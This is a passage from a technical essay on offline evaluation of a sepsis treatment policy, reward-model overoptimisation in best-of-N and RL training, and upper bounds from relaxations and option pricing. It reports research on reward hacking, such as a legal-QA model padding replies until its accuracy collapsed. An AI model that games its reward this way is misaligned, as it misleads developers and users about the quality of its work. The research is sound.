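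On this second database, weighted importance sampling estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. If we ignore discounting, a value of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients would die under the AI Clinician's policy, roughly half the recorded hospital death rate of 16.4%. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

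"Optimal" here meant optimal in the fitted model, among treatments that doctors had chosen reasonably often, since the team excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. The algorithm solved the model, but the model's optimum need not be close to the best treatment for real patients, and it may not even be stable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted similar sepsis data into 100 groups and learned a policy that was optimal in the resulting model, then repeated the procedure four times with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

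### How many patients the estimate used

The 2018 paper by Gottesman and colleagues contains the most damaging numbers for this kind of evaluation. Its co-authors include Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, all members of the AI Clinician team, and it came out some months before the AI Clinician was published. The researchers learned a sepsis policy from MIMIC-III and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these had a weight above zero, and those 25 stayed for 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the full course of treatment for only 167 patients.

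The AI Clinician was a different policy, and its second database was about 20 times as large. At the same rate of matching, roughly 500 of the database's 79,073 admissions would count. The AI Clinician's team also softened the policy for the evaluation. It followed its recommendation 99% of the time and chose something else the other 1%, so no record had a weight of exactly zero. But if the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other combinations, a single mismatch makes the numerator about 2,400 times smaller, so that record contributes almost nothing.

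The confidence limits don't protect against this. The team calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the same patients and repeating the estimate on each. If the few patients who carry most of the weight all survived, nearly every new sample gives a high estimate and the interval comes out narrow. The team warns that the interval may be biased.

### Policies that should lose

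A simple way to test an evaluation method is to apply it to an obviously bad policy. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed such a policy in one of the AI Clinician paper's own plots. The policy, which never gave any patient fluids or vasopressors, scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Gottesman and colleagues had also found that one of their estimators ranked never treating above every other policy they tried.

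This happens because the records that match "never treat" come mostly from patients who needed no treatment. In principle, the few very sick patients whom doctors left untreated should get huge weights, which would correct the imbalance. But if there are hardly any of them, the estimate describes the healthiest patients.

Jeter and colleagues argued that a similar effect favours the AI Clinician. When its recommendation for a very sick patient differs from what the doctors did, that patient's record is left out of the policy's score, so if the patient died, the death counts only in the doctors' score. They also built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

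Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They accepted the explanation of why never treating scored highly, but denied that it applied to their policy, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They argued that a policy that had simply learned to imitate the treatment of healthy patients would mostly recommend no treatment. They also objected, reasonably, that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small, unusually sick part of the data, and that one patient's chart proves little.

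The reply shows that the AI Clinician differs from a policy of doing nothing. But the estimate depends on whether the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations were typical, and the reply doesn't show that they were. As evidence that the program avoids rare decisions, the authors also reported that in 513 of the 750 groups, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. That threshold is low for evaluation, because if doctors match a recommendation 5% of the time at each of three steps, only one patient in 8,000 gets the recommended treatment at all three. In the other 237 groups, doctors chose the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less.

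They also checked the fitted model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This is good evidence that the model reproduces what happens when doctors decide as usual, where the records are plentiful, but the claim at issue was about what happens when someone decides differently.

The AI Clinician paper had a second argument, which seemed not to need any weighting. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate, and the rate rose as doses moved further away in either direction. On a graph, this makes a U with the policy's recommendation at the bottom. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats, and got a U each time. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three curves apart. Very sick patients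 get very large doses and often die, while most doses a policy can recommend are tiny by comparison. The patients whose doses are furthest from almost any recommendation are therefore just the sickest ones. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out another flaw. The graph used each patient's average dose, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counted as perfect agreement.

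### When the estimators disagree

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran the check with bad policies on a large scale. They evaluated ten policies on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using nine measures, three definitions of reward and 13 groupings of patients. With five training runs each, this came to 17,550 evaluations. The table below gives some results for a reward that subtracts points for abnormal vital signs at each step and one more point for death. Higher scores are better, and the doctors' recorded treatment scored −4.39.

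| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Standard learning algorithms produced the policies in the last two rows. Giving everyone the maximum dose scores worse than what the doctors did under weighted importance sampling, but far better under the doubly robust estimate, where it ranks second of all ten policies, behind the deep Q-network. Every policy scores well above the doctors under the doubly robust method, including the one that gives no drugs. Luo and colleagues attribute this to errors in both the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices and the value model, which the method combines.

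Random dosing helps measure how large the errors are. If doctors do better than chance, the true score for random dosing is below the doctors' −4.39, so weighted importance sampling overrated it by at least 0.55. The same method puts the deep Q-network 0.60 ahead of the doctors, which is not convincing when it puts random dosing nearly as far ahead.

The learned policies did better with the survival reward, the one closest to the AI Clinician's, and generally beat the naive ones. But even after Luo and colleagues recalibrated the doctors' estimated probabilities, some naive policies outscored the doctors under all three rewards. The study covers one database, and Luo and colleagues see promise in the learned policies for particular groups of patients. The results are stronger evidence against the evaluation methods than against the policies, which may be good or bad.

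Agreement between estimators would be only partly reassuring. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends reporting several estimators but warns that they share assumptions. If the records omit a confounder, all of them can be wrong in the same direction. Researchers can avoid this problem with a simulated benchmark, where they can run the policy and see its true value. One such benchmark, *EpiCare*, tests five common off-policy evaluation methods on artificial patients. Whether the results carry over to a hospital depends on how closely the simulated patients resemble real ones.

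### From records to trials

The AI Clinician's developers wrote in 2018 that their work "will clearly require prospective evaluation", meaning tests on new patients as they arrive, and in 2019 that it was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly. Zhao's September 2026 review still describes such evaluations as scarce across medical uses of reinforcement learning. In most treatment studies, researchers derive a policy from one or two databases and estimate its value without testing it on new patients.

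Researchers have tested how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's dose suggestions in 24 written patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studied critical care physicians who received AI advice on sepsis cases, and counted a decision as optimal if expert raters gave it the highest quality score. This is a third meaning of "optimal", besides the best policy in a fitted model and the best achievable survival. Doctors may ignore or adapt the advice, so the policy patients receive is a mixture of the AI's and the doctor's. Experiments like these matter for that reason, though they can't settle whether more patients would live.

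With good coverage and well-recorded confounders, records can support an interval for a policy's value. The AI Clinician's 84.5 was not a sound lower bound. If it had been, it would have supported a certificate of near-optimality, because no treatment can save more than 100% of patients and the policy would have been within about 8 percentage points of that.

The records contain no outcomes for treatments that nobody tried. Suppose a policy gives 90% of patients a treatment with good coverage, and 80% of those patients survive. It gives the other 10% a dose that no doctor has ever used on such patients. Without further assumptions, overall survival could be anywhere from 72%, if the new dose kills everyone who gets it, to 82%, if they all survive. More records of the old treatments would make the 80% estimate more precise, but the ten-point range would remain until somebody tried the new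 dose. The best possible treatment may also be missing from the records, so the optimum is uncertain too. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend using the data more modestly, to find out which of the decisions doctors already make work best and help other doctors copy them.

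## What happens when behaviour is selected for a high score

The developers of the AI Clinician made 500 policies and kept the one with the best score on their validation records. Developers of language models make the same kind of choice on a larger scale. They generate many replies and keep the highest-scoring one, or train the policy until high-scoring replies become common. Premise 2 requires the score to track true value for behaviour selected this way.

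### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose 100 essays have an average true value of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A judge's score is the true value plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 10. The top-scoring essay is probably good, but the judge has probably overrated it too, since a positive error helps an essay reach the top.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of this effect. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, then essays with score s have an average true value of

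m + (s − m) × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)),

where m is the average for all essays. The two variances are equal here, so only half of a score's distance above 50 is real. An essay that scores 80 is worth 65 on average.

The highest-scoring of 100 essays scores 85.5 on average but is worth 67.7, while the best essay in the batch is worth about 75. With 1,000 essays, the winner scores 95.8 and is worth 72.9. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but a larger batch contains more extreme errors, so the overstatement grows from about 18 points to 23.

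A certificate needs a limit that rarely fails, and a correction for the average overstatement does not provide one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove such a limit for errors whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Leaving aside any constant offset, the winner of N candidates is worth at least its score minus

√(2v log(N/δ)),

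with probability at least 1 − δ, where log is the natural logarithm. For 100 essays and a 5% chance of error, this comes to 39 points. Subtracting it from 85.5 gives a lower bound of about 46, which is below the value of an average essay picked at random. The limit is cautious, but even a much better one would leave a wide margin when the judge is this noisy.

These essays are a mild case of Goodhart's law, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The judge's scores overstate the winners' quality, but picking by score still works because true value rises by half a point for each extra point of score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect score doesn't necessarily make extra candidates harmful. They make the result worse on average only if bad replies are unusually common among the very highest scores.

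### The mathematics of best-of-N

Take one prompt and rank every reply the model might give by its score. Let u be a reply's position in this ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true value of replies at position u. Among N independent replies, one at position u wins if the other N − 1 all fall below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N replies could be the winner, so the winner's position has density N u^(N−1), and

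expected true value of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Whether or Where?* on this identity, which they credit to earlier work. As N grows, the choice quickly comes to depend on the top of the ranking. The highest-scoring of N samples lies in the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 0.04 for N = 4 and 0.47 for N = 64.

Suppose that Q(u) = u for the lower 99% of the ranking, so scores there are an excellent guide, but replies in the top 1% are worth only 0.2, perhaps because they contain a phrase that the reward model scores too highly.

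| N | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 11 | 10% | 0.83 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.61 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.21 |

The result improves up to N = 11 and then gets worse, even though the selected option's score keeps rising. At N = 500, the selected option does far worse than a random pick. As with the one bad option in 1,000, the problem would barely show up in an ordinary test sample.

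The identity also shows when extra replies can do harm. An extra reply changes the outcome only if it beats the current best, and its average effect depends on how Q changes between the positions of those two replies. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that the expected value can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, so does the best-of-N curve, and a developer can safely stop at the first N where one more reply no longer helps. The developer needs true values to find that N, because the scores keep rising beyond it.

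### Error tails

Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, right answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and the score is an answer's worth plus an independent error. If an answer scores 10, either it is right and the error was 9, or it is wrong and the error was 10. The probability that it is right therefore depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

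With Gaussian (normal) errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than one of 9, so the answer is almost certainly right. With Laplace errors, the density falls by the same factor for every unit, here 2.7, so an error of 10 is 2.7 times rarer than one of 9, and an error of 100 is 2.7 times rarer than one of 99. With heavy-tailed errors, the factor shrinks towards 1 as the error grows. The last column of this table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is right when errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example.

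| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | above 99.99% | 73% | 51% |

A very high score is thus excellent evidence of a right answer if the errors are Gaussian, and almost no evidence if they are heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues prove the general version for true values within a fixed range. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls, far out in the tail. As N grows, the expected true value of the winner approaches

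E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)],

where V is the true value of a random reply. For heavy-tailed errors λ is 0, and the formula gives the plain average, so an enormous search does no better than picking at random. For Laplace errors λ is a positive number, and the result levels off somewhere between the average and the best. For Gaussian errors λ is infinite, and the result approaches the best reply the model can produce.

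That best reply may still be far from the optimum, and the gap closes very slowly as N grows. When true values vary continuously, the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N), so halving it requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with N up to 512 and with correlations between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95. Gaussian errors never produced a decline, but the four heaviest-tailed error distributions produced one at every correlation, even 0.95. A high correlation delays the decline and makes it smaller.

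These results assume that errors are equally large for good and bad answers. If bad answers get more erratic scores, Gaussian errors can be harmful too. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 2 is right 67% of the time, but one that scores 5 is right only 2% of the time. As N grows, best-of-N ends up choosing wrong answers almost every time, although right answers score higher on average.

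### Why a test at one N does not cover larger N

Gui and colleagues also prove that a best-of-N curve measured up to some N cannot rule out a decline at larger N. Suppose an evaluator's errors are Gaussian, except that one reply in 100,000 triggers a fault that makes the error heavy-tailed. For N up to 100, the fault changes the expected true value by at most 0.1% of the scale, too little to notice. At N = 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate triggers the fault, and as N grows further, the expected true value falls back to that of a random pick. Without the fault, the expected true value would keep rising towards that of the best reply.

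A developer who has tested best-of-100 against trusted labels therefore needs an assumption about the rarest errors to extend the claim to best-of-10,000, because the tests at 100 provide almost no information about those errors. The same problem arises in training, where the policy comes to produce replies that its starting version would hardly ever have given.

### How often real reward models fail

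Gui and colleagues looked for such declines in public data where each answer can be checked as right or wrong. The data include 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models, on tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, which gave 65 combinations. In six of these, the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were right less often than an average answer. All six were in the programming task, which asks for short Python programs.

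Some of these failures were large. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, picking the top-scoring of N = 32 programs gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than picking at random. Nemotron-340B, a much bigger model, lost nearly 8 points. Eurus-RM-7B was the only clear case of a rise followed by a fall. It peaked at N = 2 and had lost 6 points by N = 32.

Real failures were rare in this test. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted them almost as well as a measure designed for the top scores, which weakens the case that standard benchmarks miss the problem. But a pool of 32 answers barely reaches the top 1% of scores, and the declines that theory predicts for heavy tails can start much later.

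A second experiment went up to N = 256 on two sets of mathematics problems, with four reward models. None of them showed a clear decline in accuracy when given the question and the answer in the usual format. When the researchers left out the question, one model's accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then dropped by 6 percentage points. The drop nearly disappeared when they put a placeholder in the question's place and kept the usual format, so the missing question probably did not cause it. The change in the layout of the input may have been enough to make the highest scores unreliable.

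### Training against a reward model

Training can push a policy further than best-of-N because each step builds on the previous ones. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022, using language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as a stand-in for true value. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected or trained policies using only the proxy's scores and checked the results with the gold model.

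They measured how far a policy had moved with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's replies, of the logarithm of how much more likely each reply has become. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

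where α and β depend on the proxy. Both formulas describe a rise and then a fall. For best-of-N the peak is at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to N of about 1,400. The best-of-N formula passed a real test, since the researchers chose it using data up to N = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

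Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores and a smaller fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The essay formula cannot explain the fall, since in that model true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable ones. These results are now four years old, and their lasting contribution is the experimental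 design and the shape of the curve.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M pairwise comparisons and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

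σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is an overlap factor, the share of all replies that are relevant to any one prompt.

One part of the minimum arises because a divergence of K allows about as much selection as choosing from e^K candidates, and the best of that many normal draws lies about σ√(2K) above the average. The other arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and give no information about the rest, so the developer can do no better than find the best relevant reply among those 2M. Aouad and colleagues construct a procedure whose gain comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large.

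So the gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), and once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit. If p = 1, doubling the usable divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons. A developer with 300,000 comparisons would need about 90 billion to raise the maximum gain by only 41%. If p = 0.001, each comparison is less useful to begin with, but the same doubling takes about 90 million comparisons.

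A policy can reach this limit and still be far from optimal. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the gain is at most about 5.2σ. If there are a trillion possible replies, the best is about 7σ above the average, and no one can tell from the comparisons which one it is.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 replies each. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to distinguish the two rules at this size. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The fits were only slightly worse in a harder version where random noise reversed about a third of the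 labels.

The researchers found each peak by checking the gold score at every N. A developer without a gold model would have to guess where to stop and would usually gain less. The researchers also selected from or reweighted existing replies rather than training a policy. The theory treats each reply's value as independent of the others, whereas a real reward model learns patterns that carry over from one reply to another. The close fit is still good evidence that more data brings sharply diminishing returns, but a developer should not use the formula to calculate a safe K.

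### Errors among the best answers

A policy trained to score well mostly produces replies from the top of the ranking, so errors there do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove this for the standard form of training, which maximises the score minus a penalty β for each unit of KL divergence. They assume that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the score depends only on the true value, and that scores are spread evenly too. Let g(u) be the true value of replies that score u. The trained policy's expected true value is then

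∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du.

With β = 0.1, replies that score 1 get about 22,000 times the weight of replies that score 0. A perfectly accurate score produces a policy with an expected true value of 0.900. Reversing the score's ranking of the worse half of the replies lowers this only to 0.898, but reversing its ranking of the better half lowers it to 0.595. In all three cases the policy stays close to the one it started from, with a KL divergence of about 1.3, the same as for best-of-9.

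The theorem assumes that the score depends only on true value. This is a strong assumption, because it means two equally good replies must always score the same. Skywork V1's scores for Djokovic and Farah show that real reward models don't behave like this. The theorem therefore leaves out errors in which equally good replies get different scores, but its conclusion about the top of the ranking doesn't depend on leaving them out.

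Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy there, using rubrics, which are checklists that a language model writes for each prompt. A reply's score is the weighted share of items it satisfies. Different versions of the rubrics picked the better reply 66% to 70% of the time on pairs from a weaker model, and 40% to 49% of the time on pairs from a stronger one. The researchers counted ties as errors, and two good replies often satisfy the same items, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. But a tie still doesn't show which reply is closer to the best possible.

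The rubrics improved when GPT-4.1 compared two excellent replies, identified what distinguished them and added it to the rubric. On health questions, policies trained on the original rubrics beat a comparison model 21.7% of the time, and policies trained on the most refined rubrics beat it 34.4% of the time. In longer training runs on health and finance questions, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on refined rubrics declined much later.

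### The gold model is also learned

Those comparisons treated GPT-4.1's judgements as the ground truth, and GPT-4.1 had also written the rubrics. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues also used learned models this way. A sceptic can fairly object that such experiments measure disagreement between two models, when the question is whether people would find the replies worse.

The error could go in either direction. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate long replies, the gold score keeps rising while true quality falls, and the experiment understates the damage. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Random errors in the gold model can instead make the evaluators under test look worse than they are. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the measure used as truth looks exactly like an error shared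 by all the evaluators. They propose using two measures of truth with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because noise that affects only one of them cancels.

Experiments whose answers can be checked directly avoid the objection. The programming failures that Gui and colleagues found are one example, because a program can be tested without a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of the fall came from missing answers, because the replies grew until they hit the length limit, which often cut off the final line where the answer belonged. When the model did answer, it was right about as often as before.

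This shows that training can raise a score while ruining the result, but the researchers wrote the reward by hand and included no term for correctness. A learned reward model would probably have penalised the missing answers. So experiments with real labels confirm that over-optimisation happens, but most of the detail about when it starts and how fast it grows comes from experiments with gold models. The exact location of a peak in a gold-model experiment should not be used as a safe limit for training with human preferences.

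### Remedies

Averaging several evaluators helps if their errors differ. With J evaluators whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the average score has an error variance of

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging the scores of ten judges with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, a smaller reduction than two independent judges would give. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never bring it below half. Reward models trained on similar data tend to share errors. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles (groups of evaluators whose scores are combined) reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it.

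Agreement among the judges is not a safeguard either. If every judge gives two extra points for a confident tone, their scores are the same as they would be if confident replies really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption.

Pessimism means lowering a reply's score when the evaluator is uncertain about it, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes. One way is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. If three models give one reply 9, 9 and 3 and another 7, 7 and 7, the averages are equal, but the pessimistic rule prefers the second. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts this approach to a training method that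 has no separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N and reports steady gains as N grows, whereas ordinary best-of-N improves and then gets worse. Pessimism works when the evaluator is uncertain about the replies it scores wrongly. It cannot correct an error that all the models make with confidence, and it may reject an excellent reply for being unusual.

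A developer can also limit the search. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they suspected that this result depended on their settings. Gui and colleagues used half their labelled data to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with always using N = 32. A softer rule, which picks high-scoring answers more often without always taking the top one, did equally well. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only modest benefits from such a rule, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

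*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate if the developer chooses N well, and offers a modified version that does not get worse as N grows. With the modified version, the developer would not need to find the right N, but the result would still depend on how good the reward model is.

Fresh labels during training help differently, by letting developers retrain the reward model on the kind of replies the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a training run into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed the same throughout. Retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar replies, but ordinary noise would still inflate the winners' scores.

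The most direct check for certification is to run the whole selection process on new prompts and have trusted experts judge the winners. This gives a valid estimate of the process's true value at that N, regardless of what the tails look like at larger N. But a policy that avoids a decline in true value can still be far from optimal. In the example where the top 1% of scores belong to bad replies, a developer who stops at N = 11 gets an expected true value of 0.83. The same model can write replies worth 0.99, but they score just below the bad ones, so a larger N would not reliably find them.

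## Upper bounds on an optimum that cannot be computed

Trusted experts can establish what the winners of a best-of-N process are worth, but this gives only a lower bound on the optimum. Premise 3 also requires an upper bound on what any behaviour could achieve. The usual way to get one is to solve an easier problem whose optimum is at least as high.

### Making the problem easier

Suppose a workshop has 10 hours and three possible jobs. Job A takes 6 hours and earns £60, B takes 5 hours and earns £45, and C takes 5 hours and earns £40. If we drop the time limit, the workshop can do all three and earn £145. Every plan that fits into 10 hours is still allowed, so the optimum cannot be above £145. Mathematicians call the problem without the time limit a relaxation of the original.

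We can get a better bound by replacing the time limit with a price. The workshop may now work any number of hours, but it pays £9 for each hour above 10 and receives £9 for each hour it leaves unused. A plan that fits into 10 hours earns at least as much as before, so the best total under the new rules is still an upper bound. It is also easy to find, because we can now consider each job separately. We start with £90 for 10 unused hours and charge each job £9 an hour. Job A then adds £6, B adds nothing and C loses £5, so the best total is £96. An owner who plans to do B and C for £85 therefore knows that no plan can earn over £11 more. That plan is in fact optimal. This method is called Lagrangian relaxation, and it appears in the subtitle of *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014), *Information and Lagrangian relaxations*, alongside a second method that reveals information.

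We can also get an upper bound by letting a policy use information it wouldn't have when it decides. The Klondike solver did this by looking at the hidden cards. Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, warn that the resulting bounds are often weak. Suppose a player wins £1 for heads, loses £1 for tails, and may stop at any point up to the 100th toss. On average, every stopping rule earns £0, but a player who sees all the tosses in advance can stop when their winnings peak and earn about £7.50.

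The remedy is to penalize foresight. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in an earlier paper of the same title, describe how to do this for decisions over time in general. The penalties must not lower the average value of any policy that decides without foresight, so the best result with foresight, after penalties, is still an upper bound on the optimum. The right penalties make the bound equal to the optimum, but calculating them requires the optimal value function. Researchers use an approximate value function instead, which a learned value network can supply.

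Charges could in principle tighten the Klondike bound too, but the solver would then have to find the best total after charges in every deal, which is much harder than finding any winning sequence of moves.

### When to exercise an option

Finance has the best-developed methods of this kind. An American option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price on any date until it expires. The owner can use it only once, so they must decide when to stop waiting. In a given model of share prices, the option is worth its average payoff under the best stopping rule, adjusted for interest. When an option depends on many shares, nobody can calculate this value exactly, because the number of price combinations grows exponentially with the number of shares.

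Any stopping rule gives a lower bound, which we can estimate by simulating the rule many times and averaging the payoffs. Rogers (2002), in *Monte Carlo valuation of American options*, and Haugh and Kogan (2004), in *Pricing American Options*, independently proposed the upper bound. It uses a martingale, which is a player's running total in a fair game. Let gₙ be the payoff from exercising at step n, and let Mₙ be the martingale, starting at zero. For any rule that stops at a step τ without foresight,

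E[g_τ] = E[g_τ − M_τ] ≤ E[maxₙ (gₙ − Mₙ)].

The two averages on the left are equal because M_τ averages zero, as no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable. The inequality holds because no stopping point can beat the best one on the same path. This is true for every rule, including the optimal one, so any martingale gives an upper bound on the optimum.

Rogers showed that the best martingale makes the upper bound exact. Haugh and Kogan built upper and lower bounds from any approximation to the option's price and proved that a close approximation gives tight bounds. Andersen and Broadie (2004, also described by Brown and Smith) built the martingale from an approximate policy.

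### Three coin tosses

Suppose a share costs £32. Each toss of a fair coin doubles the price on heads and halves it on tails. The owner of an option may sell one share for £40, either at once or after any of three tosses. Interest is zero. If the share price is £16, for example, exercising the option pays £24.

After the third toss, the possible prices are £256, £64, £16 and £4, and the payoffs are £0, £0, £24 and £36. Working backwards from these payoffs gives the true values in the table below, which also lists the scores of two imaginary value networks, one good and one bad.

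| Tosses so far | Share price | Payoff now | True value | Good network | Bad network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £64 | £0 | £6 | £8 | £30 |
| 1 | £16 | £24 | £24 | £22 | £30 |
| 2 | £128 | £0 | £0 | £2 | £30 |
| 2 | £32 | £8 | £12 | £14 | £30 |
| 2 | £8 | £32 | £32 | £28 | £30 |

The option is worth £15 at the start, the average of £6 and £24. The best rule is to exercise after the first toss if it is tails, and otherwise to wait until the end. An owner who could foresee all three tosses would average £20.50.

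For the lower bound, the owner exercises when the payoff is at least the average score of the two possible next situations. After the second toss, the actual final payoffs replace the scores. The good network's rule is optimal and earns £15. With the bad network, the owner waits after a first tails, because the network scores the next situation at £30 and exercising pays only £24. That rule earns £14.

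For the upper bound, we charge the owner after each toss. The charge is the network's score for the new situation minus the average of its scores for heads and tails. If tails costs £7, heads brings a refund of £7, so the charge averages zero however wrong the scores are. With the good network, two tails in a row cost £7 each. Stopping then pays £32, or £18 after the charges, and no other stopping point on that path does better. The best results for paths that start with heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails are £13, £13, £17 and £18. Their average, £15.25, is the upper bound.

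The same calculation with the bad network gives an upper bound of £19. The interval is £15 to £15.25 with the good network and £14 to £19 with the bad one, and both contain the true optimum of £15. An owner who follows the bad network's rule can still use the good network's upper bound, which certifies a gap of at most £1.25 instead of £5.

A misleading network can give a worse upper bound than uncharged foresight. If we swap the true values of the high and low share prices at each stage, the resulting charges give a bound of £25.25, which is still valid but much looser than the £20.50 from foresight alone.

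### Options on 500 shares

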